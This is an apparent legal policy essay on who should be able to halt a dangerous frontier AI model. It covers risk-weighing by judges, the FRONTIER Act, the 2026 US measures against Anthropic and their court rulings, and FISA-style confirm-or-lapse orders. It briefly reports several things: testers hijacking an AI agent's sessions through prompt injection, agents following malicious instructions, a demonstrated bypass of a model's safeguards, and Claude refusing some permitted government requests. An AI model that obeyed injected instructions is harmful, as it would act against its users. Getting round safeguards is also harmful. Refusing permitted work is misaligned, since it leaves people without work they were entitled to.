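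The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to make a similar calculation, deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. An evaluator would refer a model to the Commerce secretary for an emergency order only if the model fails that test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Two careful evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one expects it to help cure more diseases. The secretary's own finding does not require weighing benefits, so Congress could stop requiring evaluators to weigh them in emergencies.

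### A sum for a danger that nobody can check

Johnson had a better idea for what a judge should estimate, which he took from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). *Probing the Improbable* points out that an expert's figure for a tiny risk is correct only if the expert has made no serious mistake. The real chance of disaster is the sum of two parts: the expert's figure multiplied by the chance that the analysis is sound, and the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. When the expert's figure is very small, nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility of a flaw.

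In an invented example, a developer gives the judge a report that puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster over the next 14 days at one in a million. Halting the model for those 14 days would prevent the disaster but cost $20 million a day, or $280 million. If the report is right, leaving the model on costs only $1 million on average. But suppose the chance of disaster is one in 100 if the report contains a serious mistake.

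| Chance that the report is seriously wrong | Overall chance of disaster | Average cost of leaving the model on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | $11 million | Leave it on |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | $101 million | Leave it on |
| 3% | 1 in 3,300 | $301 million | Halt it |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Halt it |

Halting becomes the better choice once the chance of a serious mistake in the report passes about 2.8%. The developer's risk estimate hardly matters, because an estimate of one in a billion would lead to the same answer. The judge can therefore ignore most of the report's mathematics and concentrate on how much she trusts the people who wrote it.

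Published estimates of the chance that a safety report is wrong fall on both sides of 2.8%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be bold to put the chance of a serious flaw in the collider's safety case much below one in 1,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like one in ten or one in 100. The judge also has to guess how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong. If she puts that at one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, she should leave the model on unless she thinks the report is more than 28% likely to be wrong. The method is therefore still open to Johnson's objection to Posner's figures, but it shows the judge which questions to ask.

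### Questions a judge can answer without a physics degree

Johnson wanted judges to look at the people behind a safety claim, because someone who knows nothing about rockets can still recognize a badly run organization. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that hit the wing.

Johnson applied this to the collider. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that this one might. Physicists then argued that any black hole would evaporate, but in 2004 a respected theorist questioned that, and by 2008 the safety case relied on the survival of eight old stars. An earlier paper on the Long Island collider had described a risk of up to one in 5,000 of destroying the Earth as a comfortable margin, and the team corrected its analysis only after another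 physicist complained. A judge with no training in physics could see that the reasons kept changing and that nobody had caught an obvious mistake before publication. Johnson didn't conclude that the collider was dangerous, but he thought a court should take the complaint seriously.

Applied to AI without adjustment, his test would count against nearly every developer. The science of testing models is only a few years old, the methods change with each new model, and the staff who write safety reports work for companies racing to release products. A judge who halted a model for those reasons would have to halt all of them. She would do better to look for signs that something is wrong in this case. Even on a late-night call she could ask:

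- whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test
- whether anyone on the developer's safety staff disagreed with the decision to keep the model running, and whether she can speak to that person now
- whether the developer skipped a test that it ran on earlier models
- how often the same team has had to correct a safety report
- what the developer will see on its own monitors, and how soon, if it turns out to be wrong

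Judges have long experience with this kind of questioning. The Commerce secretary could ask the same questions, but he might have less reason to press witnesses if he had already decided what to do.

### Starbucks and the end of special deference

Since 2024, the ordinary rules have not allowed a judge who can't settle a technical dispute to simply trust the government's experts. In 2022, Starbucks fired several workers who were organizing a union in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board asked a federal judge to order their return while it pursued its case against the company. Under the test that some courts then used, the Board needed only "reasonable cause" to believe that Starbucks had broken the law. The judge was not supposed to decide whose witnesses to believe, and the Board got its injunction. Ronald Mann, a law professor, wrote that this test led to an injunction nearly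 every time the Board asked for one.

In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for eight U.S. Supreme Court justices that the National Labor Relations Board must satisfy the *Winter* test for preliminary injunctions like any other plaintiff. The Board had argued that courts should defer to its injunction requests because they defer to its final decisions, but Thomas answered that a request contains only the preliminary views of the Board's lawyers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson partly dissented. She thought judges should give weight to Congress's decision to put an expert agency in charge of labor disputes, especially since the Board's own lawyers and members review each request before it reaches a court.

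The Federalist Society's commentary *Starbucks v. McKinney* interprets the ruling as covering restraining orders as well as preliminary injunctions, and courts generally use the same four factors for both. Commerce officials seeking a restraining order on a Friday night would therefore have to make a clear showing that irreparable harm was likely. If the developer's chief engineer contradicted their witness, the judge would have to decide which was right.

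This helps guard against errors like the one in the DEBT Box case, where a judge changed his mind because of what the SEC's lawyer told him. But it may also favor the developer, because the side that wants the order loses if the judge is left unsure. A large AI company can have ten engineers on the call who know the model, while the government may have one person who has tested it for a few weeks.

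Government lawyers could cite an older decision that was more willing to act on small risks. Johnson describes a 1946 case in which a Kentucky railroad feared that a coal mine would cause a landslide onto its trains. The experts were evenly divided, and the odds of a slide hitting a train were low. The appeals court ruled for the railroad because "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". It is unclear how much of this reasoning survives *Winter*. Some appeals courts still accept "serious questions" in place of likely success when denying the injunction would do far more harm than granting it, though they require irreparable harm to be likely. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has not decided whether to accept "serious questions".

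Congress can change the test, but under the *Starbucks* ruling it has to do so explicitly. The Supreme Court had already refused, in 1944, to read the words "shall be granted" as requiring an automatic injunction. Thomas cited trademark law as explicit enough, because it tells judges to presume irreparable harm once the plaintiff is likely to win. An AI law could presume irreparable harm once a model had passed a published danger threshold, or require only reasonable cause in the first few days. The FRONTIER Act is explicit enough where it tells courts to enforce the secretary's orders without any showing of irreparable harm, but that provision does not help when the government has to ask a judge first.

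### What the government's own experts can do

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious source of advice for a secretary. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. Congress gave it up to $10 million for that year, as much as a developer could be fined under the FRONTIER Act for one day of disobedience. The center has far fewer specialists than a large developer and can't match its salaries.

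The center has shown that it can find problems a developer has missed. In 2025 its testers discovered two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the weaknesses with text that tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem within one business day. The same year the center tested models from DeepSeek and found that agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The Commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be sound, but a court would have reason to be careful with a technical finding from the Commerce Department, which also promotes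 American companies' products.

These were planned tests on models that the testers could study for some time, so they don't show how well the center would do in one night. The FRONTIER Act would make officials less dependent on voluntary access by letting the under secretary see evaluators' full reports on the largest developers, along with the supporting material. Those documents would show how a model behaved before the emergency, but officials would still need the developer's cooperation to get live logs.

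The bill would do less to make sure that the secretary listens to the experts. He would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he had already published methods for measuring the risk. The bill does not require him to publish any, so he could avoid the assessment by publishing none. A provisional order could skip the assessment even if the methods existed. A judge reviewing a final order could still reject a finding with no technical support as arbitrary, but that might happen many weeks after the model was shut down.

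In practice, the bill would leave the decision to a politician who has heard from his own staff and perhaps, briefly, from the developer. He would decide better than an uninformed judge if his staff know the model and he takes their advice. Otherwise he would know no more than the judge, and he may not have heard anyone argue the other side.

The outside evaluators are supposed to fill the gap, and the bill gives them a reason to report problems. An evaluator can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But it can also lose business if developers find it too strict. It is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger, so an evaluator's silence would be weak evidence that a model is safe. A warning would deserve more weight, but the secretary would still need someone to check it.

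### Experts on call

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 already lets a judge appoint her own expert, as Lord did, though judges rarely do. Ordinarily the two sides suggest names and argue about them, which would take the whole night. The court in Washington could instead choose in advance a dozen specialists in cybersecurity, biology and model testing, check their finances for ties to developers, and pay them to be available at short notice.

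Some advisers would need security clearances, because evidence about pathogens or hacking methods may be secret. Since 2015, the court that approves secret surveillance requests has kept a list of outside advisers it can call on in difficult cases. They are eligible for clearances, and their fields include communications technology. An AI law could set up a similar list and require developers to give an adviser immediate access to the model.

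The developer and the government should both hear what the adviser tells the judge and have a chance to answer, even if they get only 20 minutes. Otherwise one specialist's mistake could decide the case. Lord's experts testified in open court, and the appeals judges could use Brown's doubts against Lord's conclusion only because they were on the record. Finding a dozen people who understand the newest models and have no stake in any developer may be the hardest part. The most likely candidates are academics and former employees who have sold their shares, but their knowledge may be a year out of date.

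The same people could advise the secretary. The FRONTIER Act already provides for expert panels on particular dangers, but only to advise on evaluators' licenses. Congress could let the panels work on emergencies too, and require a written technical assessment within a week of any provisional order. At present the secretary must send Congress whatever assessment exists, so Congress receives none if he never asks for one. The staff who write the assessment should be able to record their disagreement with him, which would give a reviewing judge a better source than his summary.

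An adviser with a few hours and access to the model could improve some of the evidence considerably. She could run the simulated bank test 200 times instead of 20. If the model broke in 60 times, the plausible range for its success rate would narrow from 15–52% to about 24–37%. She still could not say how often it would succeed against a real bank with guards, backups and a security team, just as Brown could count fibers for months without learning how many it takes to make someone ill.

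## Who can be trusted to decide, and the 2026 US actions against Anthropic

Technical advice about a model helps only if the official receiving it wants to know whether the model is dangerous. An official might instead want to halt it because its developer criticized the president, or to win a concession in another dispute, and better advice would not prevent that. People who favor the court route think a judge is less likely to have such motives, while people who favor the agency route think officials won't act on them if they know a court can review the halt afterwards.

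In 2026 the US government took two sets of measures against Anthropic that bear on both beliefs. In February and March it labeled the company a security risk, and in June it caused the company to switch off two models. Much of what is known about the June measures comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. Mythos 5 was especially good at cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*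 that the company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. In the blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes a script he ran that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., about four hours and 40 minutes after the letter arrived, so the company was probably late, though nobody seems to have punished it. The halt was still much faster than ChatGPT's withdrawal from Italy.

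The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license to export goods and technology that have military uses. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department normally creates a new license requirement by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can avoid that delay by sending a company an unpublished "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a license for a particular activity.

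The department had often sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, naming particular customers who might be helping to develop weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had needed no license until then. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

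The legal theory had a weak point, because a person who uses Fable 5 from London receives only its answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The US government has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

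Commerce could argue more plausibly that some of the model's answers were exports, because instructions for a cyberattack may count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from them, which was the fact in dispute.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's account. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Sacks said that the bypass could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after it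 refused.

Anthropic said the bypass essentially meant asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, the company said, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a general way around them. The company conceded that someone probably would eventually, as with every other model. Its statement did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

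The two accounts agree that someone got past a safeguard. Finding flaws to fix them is ordinary defensive work, but a list of flaws also helps an attacker, so the same demonstration could look harmless to the company and alarming to an official. The risk depends on how much Fable added to what attackers could already do. An evaluator could have given the same code to Fable and to GPT-5.5 and compared the results, probably within a day or two. If the government did this, it did not publish the comparison.

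It did not publish the letter, its reasons or the legal basis either, and none of them appears to have become public since. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence to the company only verbally.

This silence left people to guess at the motive. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order as proof that he was right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Amazon partly owns Anthropic and would have little reason to exaggerate a danger there. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) suggested that a government had finally believed Anthropic's own description of Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. The motive may well have been mixed, and a written explanation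 would have given outsiders something to check.

### Eighteen days and no lawsuit

In late June the government let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the interval making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments in exchange. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that one was to proactively look for and address security risks, which goes well beyond fixing one bypass. Italy's data protection authority had similarly used its halt of ChatGPT to obtain changes unrelated to the bug that prompted it.

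No court appears to have reviewed the June order. Anthropic had sued within a week of the formal security label in March, but this time it negotiated. It had a legal reason to negotiate, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have claimed that the order violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its opinions, but it would have had to prove the motive behind a letter that gave no reasons.

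A lawsuit might also have been too slow to help. In the March dispute, a judge blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. If the company had sued over the June order on Monday 15 June and a judge had taken as long, the ruling would have come on 2 July, a day after Fable returned. A restraining order could have come sooner, but only if a judge had been willing to override a national security claim within days. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to go public, and a long court fight with the government would have worried investors.

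Supporters of agency orders can say the June order worked. If Sacks is right, officials removed a serious danger in an evening, got it fixed, and let the model return in under three weeks. But his account also suggests they had time to ask Anthropic for a fix and wait for its refusal. A judge could probably have heard both sides in that time, although the government would have struggled to name a law Anthropic was breaking. If Anthropic is right, hundreds of millions of people lost a product over a trivial finding. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which account is closer to the truth, and no procedure existed to settle it.

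### The "supply chain risk" label

The earlier dispute left a much fuller record because it went to court. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it asked the company to allow all lawful uses of them. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government would treat the company as essential to national security and make it supply its models without the restrictions.

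At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on his social network, Truth Social, for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on Monday 2 March explaining why the company was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to the appeal brief, Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive one of the documents until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

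These measures raise the question of how far to trust a cabinet secretary who says that an AI company endangers national security and that he has to act at once. They did not halt a model, because the public could still use Claude.

### What the California judge found

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains why the government's case largely failed.

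Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. On 17 March he swore to the court that this was reasonably likely. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it had no access to a model once the department had installed it, that the model could not change by itself, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. In his next sworn statement, a week after the first, Michael did not repeat the claim. The government's lawyers later told the court that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern".

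As in the DEBT Box case, the company could have corrected the error in a short phone call. Michael made the error under oath, but he dropped the claim within a week, once the company could answer him in court.

Lin also found that Hegseth skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He had to consider less drastic measures and tell congressional committees why they would not work, but the record contained only a stock phrase saying that none was available. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. The FRONTIER Act would leave a similar gap, because the Commerce secretary could choose who prepares the technical assessment.

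She concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government, which violated the First Amendment. Her strongest evidence was the government's conduct. Hegseth had been ready to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally finalized the label, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April other officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's latest model for cyber defense.

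Lin also held that Anthropic had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because nobody had shown that the matter was urgent. She accepted that the government can act first in a real emergency, for example when a terrorist group might move its money. Her reasoning would therefore not stop an official from halting a runaway model without notice, though it would make it harder to claim an emergency that the official could not describe.

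### The Washington court and the opposite result

Challenges under the second law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges there refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed that harm against what their order called "judicial management" of how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict, a phrase quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

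On 25 September the same judges upheld the label, two to one. Section 3252, the law in the California case, defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while section 4713, the law in the Washington case, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and found it enough that Anthropic's training of Claude might limit what the military could do with it.

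The two courts also weighed the same facts differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly and that nobody at the agency had complained of bad faith. The Washington majority treated such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail soldiers in combat, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

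The two courts also disagreed about procedure. Both laws require officials to take certain steps before excluding a supplier, and the department had not taken all of them. Lin did not consider this harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had heard from the company, but the Washington majority did.

| | June directive | Label under section 3252 | Label under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
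| How fast it took effect | Models off within five hours | Announced on 27 February, formal on 3 March | Formal on 3 March |
| Reasons | Not published | A four-page memo written after the announcement | Largely the same record |
| First ruling | None | Blocked 17 days after Anthropic sued | Left in force 30 days after Anthropic sued |
| Final ruling by that court | None | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |
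| Position in early December 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, the best known of whom had served Democratic presidents, supported the request. They called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three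 major cases since 2018.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. For now, defense contractors may still have to remove Anthropic's products under one law, even though a judge has blocked the label under the other.

### What the split says about later review

The results depended heavily on a few words in each statute, which matters to anyone relying on courts to correct an agency afterwards. If Congress gives an official power over "any person" who might cause a disruption, a court may uphold a decision that another judge considers revenge. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is narrower than section 4713's because it covers only listed kinds of incident above a fixed scale. This limit would help a developer more than a general promise of court review.

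The treatment of skipped steps is more worrying for developers. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act entitles them to notice, a chance to fix the problem and a hearing. If a secretary skipped one of these and the developer sued, the secretary could cite the September ruling and argue that the omission was harmless. The developer would cite the same appeals court's ruling a month earlier that the Defense Department should have warned Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before putting it on a list of military companies. Congress could avoid the argument by stating that an order lapses if the secretary misses a required step.

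Review also came faster in California than it would under the bill. Lin blocked the label 27 days after Hegseth announced it. A developer that received a provisional order under section 8 and asked for a hearing the same day could still be waiting on day 27 for the secretary's decision, and it could not bring an ordinary lawsuit until there was a final order. If the June halt had been a provisional order, it would have ended on day 18 with no court involved. The developer and Congress would at least have had a written description of the danger, and the secretary would have had to publish the order rescinding the halt.

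Judges have political leanings too. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who ruled for his administration in Washington. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, chosen by President George H. W. Bush. She thought section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252. The rulings are at least as consistent with differences in legal philosophy as with party loyalty, but a developer's chances would still depend partly on which judge heard its case.

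In its AEGIS draft, Anthropic chose a trial court whose rulings go to the same appeals court that ruled against the company. The draft is dated four days after that ruling. Anthropic had probably written most of it by then, but it did not switch to a friendlier court before the draft leaked. The draft would ban deference to the department, which was the main reason the company lost.

### Officials the president can fire

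Congress could once give a regulator some independence from the White House by making it a commission whose members the president could fire only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without accusing her of neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

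This does not weaken the FRONTIER Act, which gives the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president could always fire. But Congress probably can't improve the bill by giving the power to an independent AI commission, which would otherwise be an obvious compromise between a secretary and a judge. Requiring a second official to sign the order would not help much, since the president can fire both. These limits strengthen the case for involving a judge at some point, but they don't show that the judge has to come first.

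A president can't dismiss state officials either. Under California's proposed plan, the state could order an emergency shutdown whatever the White House thought of the company. But governors have political motives too, and a governor of California might find it hard to halt a company that pays a lot of tax there.

### Ninety days at a time

The Energy Department's 90-day orders to aging power plants show how an administration can act faster than courts can rule, without defying them. Under the Federal Power Act, a challenger must first ask the department to reconsider, and the department can take 30 days to respond. A challenger who objects on the first day therefore reaches a court with about two months left on the order. Most appeals take longer than that, and the department issues a new order before judges are ready to rule.

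This is how the Campbell coal plant kept running for more than a year before a court struck down one of the orders keeping it open, even though Michigan's utility regulators disputed that there was an emergency. The same court deferred to Hegseth, but it does not always side with the executive. It seems more willing to question a claim about the electricity supply than one about a war.

A developer facing a final order under the FRONTIER Act could sue without first asking the department to reconsider, so the wait should be shorter than at Campbell. The developer would still have to challenge a new finding every three months.

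### Would either bill have stopped the June directive?

The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft each contain an exclusivity clause meant to stop officials from halting a model in some other way. A developer might expect either clause to rule out another letter like the one in June.

The FRONTIER Act's clause probably would not apply. It covers only halts over an imminent catastrophe, and Commerce officials could say that they were protecting national security instead. They would have a good argument, because a bypass that finds minor software flaws comes nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Perversely, the secretary would then have to follow section 8 for a grave danger but could use export controls for a smaller one. Sacks's talk of a cyberweapon would help Anthropic argue that the government did fear a catastrophe. But if officials gave no reasons, as in June, a court would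 have nothing to compare with the clause.

Commerce could also deny that it had halted anything, because the June letter restricted access by foreigners and Anthropic then chose to switch the models off for Americans as well. A judge might not find this persuasive, since the company had no other way to obey.

The AEGIS draft does better on the first point, because it restricts suspensions whatever the reason. On its face it would bar Commerce from suspending a model by letter. But the department could again say that a license requirement is not a suspension, and quote Cimino's assurance that export controls would survive. Anthropic may have decided that no administration would sign a bill that gave up export controls on AI.

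Neither clause would have prevented the supply chain label, because the label restricted who could buy from Anthropic but did not halt its models. A president who wanted to hurt a developer could still use the government's purchasing power, and the company would have to rely on the First Amendment, as Anthropic did.

To enforce an exclusivity clause, a developer would have to argue that the secretary had acted entirely outside his powers, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to export controls. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such claims succeed only when an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The clause would therefore have to be clear for the developer to have much chance of winning.

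Congress could specify that any federal order counts as a halt if the developer can comply only by cutting off users in the United States, no matter which law the official cites. It could then let the developer take that question to a judge within days. The government would want an exception for orders that stop anyone from sending a model's weights abroad, which seems reasonable because a hostile state that obtained them could run the model without safeguards. But even a control limited to the weights would deny many of a developer's foreign employees access to them. Rozenshtein points out that the company may need these researchers to fix the problem.

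## Agency orders that lapse unless a court confirms them

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, so the government never had to justify it to a judge. The first lawsuit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, on 23 June, according to War on the Rocks. That was 11 days after the models went offline and a week before the Commerce Department relented.

A confirm-or-lapse order would have forced a decision sooner. The agency could still switch off a model at once, but its order would end on a set date unless a judge approved it. With a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge by 19 June or let both models return.

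### The case for a deadline

The best arguments for agency orders concern the first few hours, and those for judges concern the following weeks. A drafter who accepts both can let an agency's order stand overnight and have it lapse unless a court confirms it.

The government would also have to sue to keep an order in force, so a judge would examine every order that outlasts the deadline, even if the company would rather negotiate, as OpenAI did in Italy. Section 21C of the securities law instead leaves it to the firm to seek a judge's review. The deadline may also discourage weak orders, as it may have done at EPA.

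There may also be a constitutional reason to make orders lapse unless a court confirms them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court within a short fixed time and carry the burden of proof, and that the court must rule promptly. Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces. If they decide that it does, a law that leaves the developer to sue to lift an order would be hard to defend, while a confirm-or-lapse law would already meet most of *Freedman*'s requirements. The government would reply that it was stopping a cyberattack, not censoring speech, and it might win.

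### Who proposes it for AI

Anthropic's June framework comes closest to proposing such an order, with a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic, which would be subject to such a law, dropped the option from its October draft.

No federal bill with a public text appears to make agency orders lapse unless a court confirms them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the main contenders as of September, and those that would let the government halt a model leave the decision to an official. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, does the same. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made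 inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have promised both emergency authority and due process, and they could still choose to require court confirmation.

For now, we have to reason from statutes on other subjects. One is Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, under which an EPA order ends after 60 days unless the agency sues. A law on spying sets a much shorter deadline and a more complete procedure.

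### How the surveillance law handles emergencies

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after a Senate investigation found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. Before officials can tap a suspected foreign agent's phone inside the United States, they must normally persuade a judge of a special court that there is probable cause (reasonable grounds) to believe the target is a foreign agent.

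In an emergency the attorney general can start the surveillance before a judge approves it. The rule, in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, works like this:

1. The attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to get a court order and that the facts would justify one.
2. When he authorizes the surveillance, he or someone acting for him must tell a judge of the court.
3. He must file a full application as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
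4. If the judge refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the surveillance stops.
5. The government then generally can't use what it collected, in court or anywhere else. The attorney general can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

In an emergency, the judge looks at the evidence later, but the standard is the same. The attorney general must already believe that he could win the judge's approval. In 2006 Alberto Gonzales, then the attorney general, complained that this made the emergency power slower than it looked, because several layers of lawyers had to be satisfied before he could sign. The FRONTIER Act makes the first step easier by letting the Commerce secretary act on a "preliminary determination".

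Step 5 has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a court can stop the government from using a recording but can't give a developer back a lost week. Congress could make the government pay the developer's losses whenever a judge refuses to confirm an order. At the first section's invented rate of $20 million a day, a week would cost $140 million, which might deter officials from acting on a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Publishing the judge's reasons for refusing would cost almost nothing and would still embarrass a secretary who had signed a bad order.

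The same law also lets less senior officials act temporarily. If a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully watching abroad turns out to have entered the United States, and losing track of him would endanger someone's life, the head of the agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours, but must promptly notify the attorney general and ask for emergency authorization. An AI law could similarly let the under secretary halt a model for a day and the secretary for a week, and require a judge's order for anything longer. The secretary would then find it harder to avoid a decision by never answering his staff, because a halt would already be in force.

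### How long the agency should have

Congress extended the surveillance law's limit from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001, and to seven days in 2008. It also lengthened Section 303's original one-day limit. A day evidently wasn't long enough to prepare a case, so a 24-hour limit in an AI law would probably be lengthened too.

Each extra day makes a mistaken halt more expensive. The last column below shows how many alarms must be genuine for halting first to be worthwhile if a mistaken halt lasts until the deadline, using figures from the invented example in the first section.

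| Longest halt without a judge's approval | Where the law has used this limit | Cost of a mistaken halt | Share of alarms that must be genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Holding someone arrested without a warrant, as a general rule | $40 million | 4% |
| 3 days | Emergency surveillance, 2001 to 2008 | $60 million | 6% |
| 7 days | Emergency surveillance since 2008 | $140 million | 12% |
| 74 days | EPA orders under section 303, if the agency sues | $1.48 billion | 60% |

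The drafter also has to decide what happens if the judge hasn't ruled by the deadline. Emergency surveillance stops, whereas an EPA order continues for 14 more days once the agency has sued. Stopping is the safer rule for a wiretap. For an AI model, it would let a dangerous system come back on because a hearing overran, which would give the developer a strong reason to delay. A fair compromise would extend the order by two or three days if the government had applied on time, and exclude any delay the developer requested from the time limit.

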